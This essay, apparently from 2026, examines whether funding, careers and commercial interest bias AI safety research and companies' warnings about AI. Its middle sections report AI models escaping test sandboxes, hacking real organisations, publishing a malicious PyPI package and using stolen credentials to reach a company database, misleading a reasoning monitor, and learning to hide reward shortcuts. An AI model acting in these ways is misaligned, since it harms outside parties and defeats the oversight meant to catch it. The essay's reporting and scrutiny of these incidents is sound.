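Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding. This comparison favours company-funded papers, which needed 570 citations to count, while papers with public or charitable funding needed 893. The thresholds differ because Gnewuch and Ruas used each group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h of the group's papers have at least h citations each. This number is higher for groups with more highly cited papers. They appear to have calculated the percentages by dividing each group's index by its number of papers.

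Citations show that people use or discuss a paper, not that it is right. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that researchers often cite companies for tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and that companies hire people who are already well known. The correlation between funding and citations was weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the usual way to estimate that share is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2 per cent.

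They also found that company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 per cent more than average. Papers with other funding, and papers with none, tended to cite their own group even more strongly, so this is weak evidence that company funding creates an echo chamber. Researchers who share a funder often share subjects and methods too, and would probably cite each other anyway.

The study provides very little evidence about quality, and it covers AI research in general, not just safety. But it does suggest that mistakes in company-funded papers will reach more people.

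### When companies report their own failures

Some of the most embarrassing findings about AI models have come from the companies that made them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment. According to The Decoder, they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave it to them.

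Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real targets in the belief that they were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said that Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that the targets were real.

In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model was more likely to state that it might do harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

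Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

In October Anthropic assessed another incident, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had discovered during its own tests. The institute had set several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models had tried to insert malicious code into a public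 software project and had created fake identities online. In its assessment, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Google described a different kind of mistake that month in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, which taught the model to hide them. The model openly discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

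### Candour, pressure or public relations?

These reports are more credible than good news from the same companies, because a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product. It is harder to tell from them how honest the companies are in general.

Outside pressure explains much of the timing of Anthropic's disclosures. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar incident, and the organisations that Claude broke into might have noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the British institute published its findings on 4 August, so Anthropic couldn't have kept that incident secret. METR had also called for independent investigations of such incidents. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It widened the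 search to 481 million transcripts only after that, and found nothing else as serious.

Pressure doesn't fully explain Anthropic's disclosures. Nobody forced the company to publish the Mythos 5 transcript in full or to describe a monitor that would have failed. But METR was going to examine the same incidents, and Anthropic would have looked worse if METR had rejected Anthropic's original explanation first.

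The reports could also help Anthropic's reputation. The company presents itself as taking danger seriously, and it cited the incidents as a reason to slow AI development, which it already supported. It also said that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use and that its newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer ones. Anthropic warned that the newer models might behave differently in reality, because they took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Outsiders have more reason to check these comparisons than the admissions, because Anthropic benefits if people believe the comparisons.

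Google's admission of its training mistake is harder to attribute to pressure, since the mistake harmed no outsiders who might have complained. But Google used the mistake to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The admission therefore did Google little harm and supported a policy it already had.

A company that discloses five incidents may have had only five, or it may have had twenty and hidden the rest. Finding out which requires an outsider to look at what the company didn't publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly allows this, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. If METR found other serious incidents that Anthropic had known about and left out, the September report would look like a response to pressure, but if it searched widely and found none, candour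 would become a better explanation.

Setting rules for reporting in advance would also help. Anthropic says it is drawing up criteria for what it will report about its models' behaviour and when. Outsiders could then check whether it follows them when a finding could hurt its business, for instance just before it launches a model. They could also compare how long the company takes to publish flattering and unflattering findings.

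### The missing comparison

Economists can estimate how much sponsorship changes the results of drug trials because companies and universities have tested the same drugs. AI safety has no study that compares a large number of results from company and independent researchers answering the same questions about the same models. Without one, nobody can say whether working for an AI company biases the findings, or by how much.

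METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a partial substitute. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work and found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

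METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic about the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. After Anthropic's next report came out in August, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

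*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best guess but left out how close to two that guess was and how uncertain.

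In these reviews, METR never found a risk clearly greater than Anthropic had said. Where it disagreed, it was because Anthropic had been too sure of a reassuring conclusion. That fits a mild bias in the company's favour, but it also fits a reviewer's habit of looking for weak points, and METR would have little to show for its work if it agreed with everything. The reviewers mostly judged evidence Anthropic had gathered, so they could find flaws in its argument more easily than dangers it had missed.

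For Mythos 5, there are something closer to two separate answers, one from the British institute and one from Anthropic. The institute replayed its own incident, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic had found much the same when it replayed the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the situation was real. Both also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, though both had reason to wonder whether those models simply recognised a test.

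This agreement is a good reason to believe the findings about Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence about company research in general, because Anthropic knew that the institute was studying the same model and would publish. A proper comparison would include results that companies produced without expecting anyone to check them. It would also help if each company's researchers tested their rivals' models as well as their own. If they were lenient only towards their employer's models, differences in skill or method could not easily explain it.

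## Do grants, jobs and esteem outside the companies distort safety research?

Researchers at non-profits and universities rarely own shares in an AI company, and they don't need a company's communications staff to approve their papers. They still need salaries and computing power, and in 2026 a single organisation provided much of the money for both.

### Who pays for research outside the companies

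Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives away money for wealthy donors. Most of it comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

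Other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and a group of advisers estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the fund derived the grants in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* from these estimates. It planned to distribute roughly $20 million to $40 million in 2026, some of it for climate change and animal welfare.

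The British government's Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI, typically pays between £50,000 and £1 million per project. The whole fund is worth about a quarter of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The AI Safety Fund is smaller still, at just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the fund's backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn.

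Coefficient has also started to decide which organisations get founded. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 forum post by a Coefficient employee, says that staff look for gaps in the field, find people to found organisations that would fill them, and fund those organisations. The post's examples include a scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Coefficient approved one grant, $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first talking to the institute's founder.

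Some groups depend heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient gave about 96 per cent of the roughly $50 million for which Epoch states amounts.

Coefficient has good reason to want accurate research. If AI turned out to be less dangerous than its staff think, Coefficient could spend the money on malaria instead. But a grantee who discovered this might lose her next grant, and perhaps her job, so she has less reason to welcome the discovery. Coefficient's grantmakers are somewhere in between, since their careers also depend on AI safety remaining a good cause.

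### Could money from AI companies pay for their critics?

Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. When he joined, Fortune (2025) noted that Sam Bankman-Fried had earlier backed several efforts to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe while FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, held a $500 million investment in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the sale of its stake for $884 million helped repay its customers.

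Much more Anthropic money may be coming. The company's founders have pledged to give away shares that Pollard valued at $112 billion, based on the November 2026 listing price. One per cent of that is about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Critics fear that Anthropic's staff, who grow rich because investors trust the company, will donate to the non-profits that judge whether it deserves that trust. Karnofsky has acknowledged that staff could be "a major source of donations" for possible outside reviewers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The article also quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

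Nobody has tested that prediction. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. But Elmore has a stake in the argument, and Coefficient may instead think her campaign won't work.

If donors do tilt the field, they will probably tilt it towards the belief that AI is very dangerous but that good research can make it safe enough. Transformer expects little of the new money to reach groups that want to halt AI, or groups that want companies to build it with fewer rules. Most would go to people who hold this middle view. Anthropic's staff have reason to like it, because it justifies both their caution and their product. So do philanthropists who pay for technical research, and the researchers they pay. Outsiders should therefore examine the claim that responsible companies can manage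 the danger at least as carefully as the claim that the danger exists.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay about these ties, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence is too strong. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees who investigate grants to disclose relatives, romantic partners, close friends and former employers whose interests might overlap with their work. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or take the employee off the grant.

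According to the same policy, many staff have close personal ties to groups that benefit from the grants. Outsiders can't see what the staff disclose. The lawyers' recommendations also depend on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and one may be hard to find in a field where most of the qualified people know each other.

### Several funders, or a different kind of payment

One reply is that a group with several funders can risk offending any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) makes this case for FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies weaknesses in AI systems. Its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund.

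Those five funders of FAR.AI are not fully separate, because Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, who is behind SFF, also put money into the AI Safety Fund. Still, FAR.AI could probably survive if one of the five withdrew, whereas Epoch might not survive the loss of Coefficient. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains that SFF matches gifts from other donors to try to make organizations less dependent on a single funder.

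Grantees also criticise AI companies in public. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to do harm, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving mentioned that investigation approvingly when it announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, so criticising OpenAI doesn't seem to have hurt Redwood. A harder test would be a grantee publishing something very damaging about Anthropic, where Coefficient has closer personal ties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, and it has still reported complaints about Coefficient. But we can't tell from published criticism how much criticism people kept to themselves.

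Some groups take the companies' money openly. Epoch AI worked with OpenAI to develop FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI models, and has also done work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable. Epoch also keeps part of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares. It says these would gain value in the situations where its work matters most, but they also give Epoch, which measures AI progress, a small reason to hope that progress impresses investors.

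Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that people who evaluate AI models should receive fair payment, as evaluators do in older industries. Companies ordinarily pay the accountants who audit them, but Enron's case shows that this arrangement doesn't guarantee a reliable audit.

### METR refuses the money but needs the access

METR, the group that reviewed Anthropic, has gone furthest in refusing company money. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organiser TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. METR now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security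 Institute as supporters, and earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office.

METR's rules on gifts from AI company staff have become stricter. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was telling Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. It now says it can't accept donations made or directed by any employee of a leading AI company. METR gave up this money just as Anthropic's staff were becoming rich enough to donate a lot of it, which is better evidence of independence than a policy that cost it no donations.

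But the rule doesn't cover investors. METR has received money on SFF's recommendation, and according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he still owns shares, some of METR's money comes from someone who profits when Anthropic does well. METR also accepts a lot of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

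Access to models and internal information is harder for METR to refuse than money, because it can't do its most useful work without that access. It first tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. METR later insisted, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should describe those tests as audits.

By 2026 METR had negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. None of the companies had the right to approve the report. But any could withdraw without METR revealing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also remove their own confidential information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered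 the missing material very relevant to its conclusions.

METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It was slow to object to redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. A careful scientist might leave out such a claim anyway, so the test is whether METR would have dropped an equally shaky flattering claim, which only someone who had seen the drafts could judge.

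METR stands by its conclusions, and it did not have to describe these compromises. Its candour about them makes the report's contents more believable. The report is a poor guide to which company is safest, because METR deliberately avoided that question.

### Jobs, friends and enjoyable work

Researchers can also depend on people who don't give them grants. The best-known way into the field is MATS, a fellowship that matches beginners with experienced mentors. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each intake. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

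When so many people compete for so few places, they have good reason to work on what the mentors like. For its summer 2026 intake, MATS offered some 600 applicants a test of "research taste", and about 394 took it. The test asked them to assess an imaginary research direction, which may select for good judgement or for agreement with whoever marks it. MATS also trains future grantmakers. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient offers fellows the chance to investigate grants and help create new organisations.

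Employers often hire people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he knows than to vet a stranger. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from AI companies, and Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025, now works there. People who move between these organisations bring useful knowledge, but they also judge the work of former colleagues and possibly of future employers.

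Enjoyment is another motive. Someone who loves taking machines apart will find it easy to believe that AI safety depends on doing the same to AI models. Many young researchers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a model do. The computer scientists Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that everyone had a reason to join in, since students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

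Hendrycks may be right, but he runs an organisation with different priorities, and nobody has measured how much of the field's popularity comes from enjoyment, money or promising results. Researchers who choose the problems they like do little harm as long as their tastes differ, but a small group with similar training may all like the same problems.

Researchers also often post work on the field's own forums, LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. In 2023 the computer scientist David Krueger listed the reasons people gave him for avoiding academic conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long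 time in AI.

Transformer concludes that ideas in AI safety don't get enough scrutiny. Its evidence is mostly interviews and personal connections, which show that the conditions for groupthink exist. The most concrete harm in the article is duplicated work. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering old methods, which wastes time but isn't the same as reaching false conclusions.

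### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

A more specific complaint is about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and some people thought she had invented a new word. She may only have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could make sentences. When Terrace reviewed videos of Nim's lessons, he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. In 1979 he reported finding no good evidence of grammar.

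Summerfield and colleagues argue that some researchers on scheming make similar mistakes. They rely on striking anecdotes, attribute human motives to models too easily, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues suggest one reason is that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and worried people may read too much into odd behaviour. A small, close-knit set of authors, who already thought that very powerful AI might be near, wrote most of the papers.

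The overlap between authors is weak evidence of bias, because for years few other people wanted to work on the subject. Part of the criticism also no longer holds after the break-ins of 2026, which people can see were dangerous without relying on a theory of scheming.

The models' reasons are harder to establish, and the comparison with chimpanzees still seems useful here. Anthropic's first explanation of Claude's break-ins, which it later withdrew, was too generous to its own model. So wishful interpretation can make a model look more innocent or more sinister, depending on who interprets its behavior.

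Terrace's example also shows that a committed researcher can reject the conclusion he hoped to reach. He could do so because he had recordings to review, and Anthropic similarly revised its view by examining its records more closely.

### How well can experts recognise good research?

Social pressure would matter less if everyone could easily see which research was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how far experienced safety researchers agree about this. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience.

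At first, two researchers choosing between two proposals preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, researchers who had not taken part in it agreed 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues built their final test only from these confident judgements, and only from proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that experts match the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time on the remaining 92 pairs, which are the clearest cases. The best AI model matched it 60 per cent of the time.

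In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading wouldn't resolve the 23 per cent in which the researchers had different expectations about how AI behaves, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, or another 21 per cent in which they put different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of success.

Researchers can disagree this much and still be better than chance at picking the better proposal. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each researcher picks it 62 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two researchers will then both be right about 38 per cent of the time and both be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, so they will agree about 53 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, 77 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 87 per cent of the time.

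But those assumptions may make the researchers look better than they are. All ten came from MATS or from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, so they may share opinions as well as knowledge. They could agree with each other because they hold the same mistaken belief.

The study may also make experts look worse than they are. A commenter on the forum announcement of *TASTE* worked out that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. An employer or grantmaker can take longer. Finished research is also easier to judge than a proposal, at least when it includes data that others can examine.

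Grantmakers have many proposals to judge. If they can learn only a little about a proposal's quality by reading it, it is sensible to ask who wrote it, who trained the author and what other people think of her, because a good reputation is some evidence of good work. But a good reputation also helps a researcher win the grant that pays for her next papers, which then improve her reputation, while a stranger with an equally good idea may never get started. And a grantmaker who asks three colleagues about an applicant may hear the same opinion three times, because all three got it from the same mentor.

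## Are warnings about AI explained by what the warners gain?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the most advanced American AI models were dangerous. They wanted the government to regulate such models and independent experts to test them before release. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, looks at what they had to gain from the warnings.

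### Marketing, distraction and capture

Critics have accused the companies of three different things:

- **Marketing.** Talk of danger makes a product sound powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sums up the idea, which he rejects: an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. In a milder version, warnings make a company look trustworthy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.
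- **Distraction.** Talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers. Her example was military AI systems that already help to kill people.
- **Regulatory capture.** The companies want rules that they can live with and their smaller rivals can't. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He has also dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

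An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Neither reply rules out a commercial motive, but a company gives up more by pausing training than by calling for regulation.

Some staff at AI companies play down dangers that the companies would stress if the warnings were marketing, including the danger of products now on sale. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a September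 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as one of the company's main advantages.

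If companies' warnings were meant to distract from present harms, the companies would keep quiet about those harms. Their research record partly fits this, since they publish little about misinformation, for instance. But the Associated Press also lists hacking by AI systems among the subjects the companies would rather avoid, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their own models. Warnings can also distract unintentionally, since even a sincere one about extinction can draw press coverage away from military AI.

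If the capture accusation is right, companies will ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. To find out whether a company wants rules like this, one has to read the laws it proposes.

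### Are people with nothing to sell also worried?

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false", arguing that experts without ties to big AI companies are just as worried as those with them, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander also says a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander has an interest too. He has written about the dangers of AI for years. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites as evidence. But he mostly argues from public facts, which readers can check.

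In his first reply, Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or do something comparable, such as permanently depriving people of control over their future. About 72 per cent thought safety research should have higher priority. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

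Grace runs the survey at AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community, so anyone who doubts that community's motives has reason to check her methods. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2023 edition and calls the others very similar. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team also paid participants so that it wouldn't hear only from enthusiasts. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

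With a response rate that low, worried researchers could dominate the results if they were more likely to reply. Suppose that only a quarter of all AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. If 30 per cent of them replied and 10 per cent of the other researchers did, they would make up half of the respondents.

A gap that wide seems unlikely. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines gave a median chance of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject.

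The wording of the question may affect the results as much as who replied. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for some versions of the extinction question and 10 per cent for another, so the share of researchers who give "at least 10 per cent" probably depends on which version they are asked.

In a rough comparison from the 2023 survey, the median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was at least 5 per cent both in companies and in universities. This shows that university researchers are worried too, but it doesn't establish Alexander's claim that the two groups are equally worried. The companies' advertising is unlikely to be the source of the university researchers' worry, because AI researchers gave the same median chance in 2016 as in 2023, and in 2016 OpenAI was less than a year old and had nothing to sell.

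Most of these researchers don't work on safety and would gain little from a public scare, and some might lose by it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, which could mean less money and attention for their own field.

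Widespread worry can still be mistaken. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think such forecasts are very reliable, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to predict its effects. The survey is better evidence that people other than companies and fundraisers are worried than that their worry is correct.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, a professor in Montreal, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before he left in 2023 to speak about the danger, so he fits better among the people who gave up a company job.

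### Did the warnings come before the companies?

Amodei is Alexander's main example of a leader who worried about AI long before he could profit from doing so. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to handle superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and according to Alexander, Amodei didn't work in technology at all. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped AI developers could cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field.

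Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 proposal that companies coordinate to slow AI down therefore resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, when his bosses disliked the idea.

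Similarly, Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Shares that Amodei acquired after 2021 can't have caused a belief he held in 2013. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about how he and his company use the belief now, because a person can hold a view for thirteen years and still choose when to repeat it, how forcefully, and what to ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't cause a researcher's resignation in September 2026, but the Associated Press reported that they saw it as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders of the industry, just when they needed new investors.

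### Would it be a foolish plot?

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to Alexander's third reply. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, recounts that Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI in January. Over the following months, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public and called for an industry slowdown. It then released the model anyway and filed to sell shares. By mid-June the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models. Stan argues that the company's warnings were turned against it. A firm that tells governments its products could be catastrophic makes it easier for them to shut those products down.

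Five months later Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The warnings may have reassured investors, put some off, or made no difference compared with the company's sales. Nobody can know without knowing what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

Even a clear loss wouldn't rule out a self-interested motive, because companies often try things that turn out badly. Alexander's replies work well against the accusation that executives invent a danger they don't believe in, but much less well against the accusation that they believe in the danger and also notice that talking about it can help them.

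### People who gave up money

The warnings from Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are harder to explain by opportunism. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he refused to promise OpenAI that he would stay silent. Only later did the company say that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his announcement. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press to sound sensible. This is one person's account of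 private conversations, but if the warnings were marketing, we would expect them to exaggerate their fears in public.

He criticised both his former employers. Fortune (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he also said he didn't believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks. Someone who merely wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably have left out the concession about its current conduct.

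Alexander thinks Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in shares. The figure could be lower, since departing employees can often keep shares they have already earned. Both men also gained something. Kokotajlo now runs a well-known non-profit that publishes AI forecasts, and one of Coxon's posts got 24 million views in its first days. But neither could be sure of a good reception when he resigned, and there were safer ways to seek attention.

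Their sacrifices are good evidence that they meant what they said, but don't show that they are right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. In 2011, for example, a retired New York transit worker, Robert Fitzpatrick, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May.

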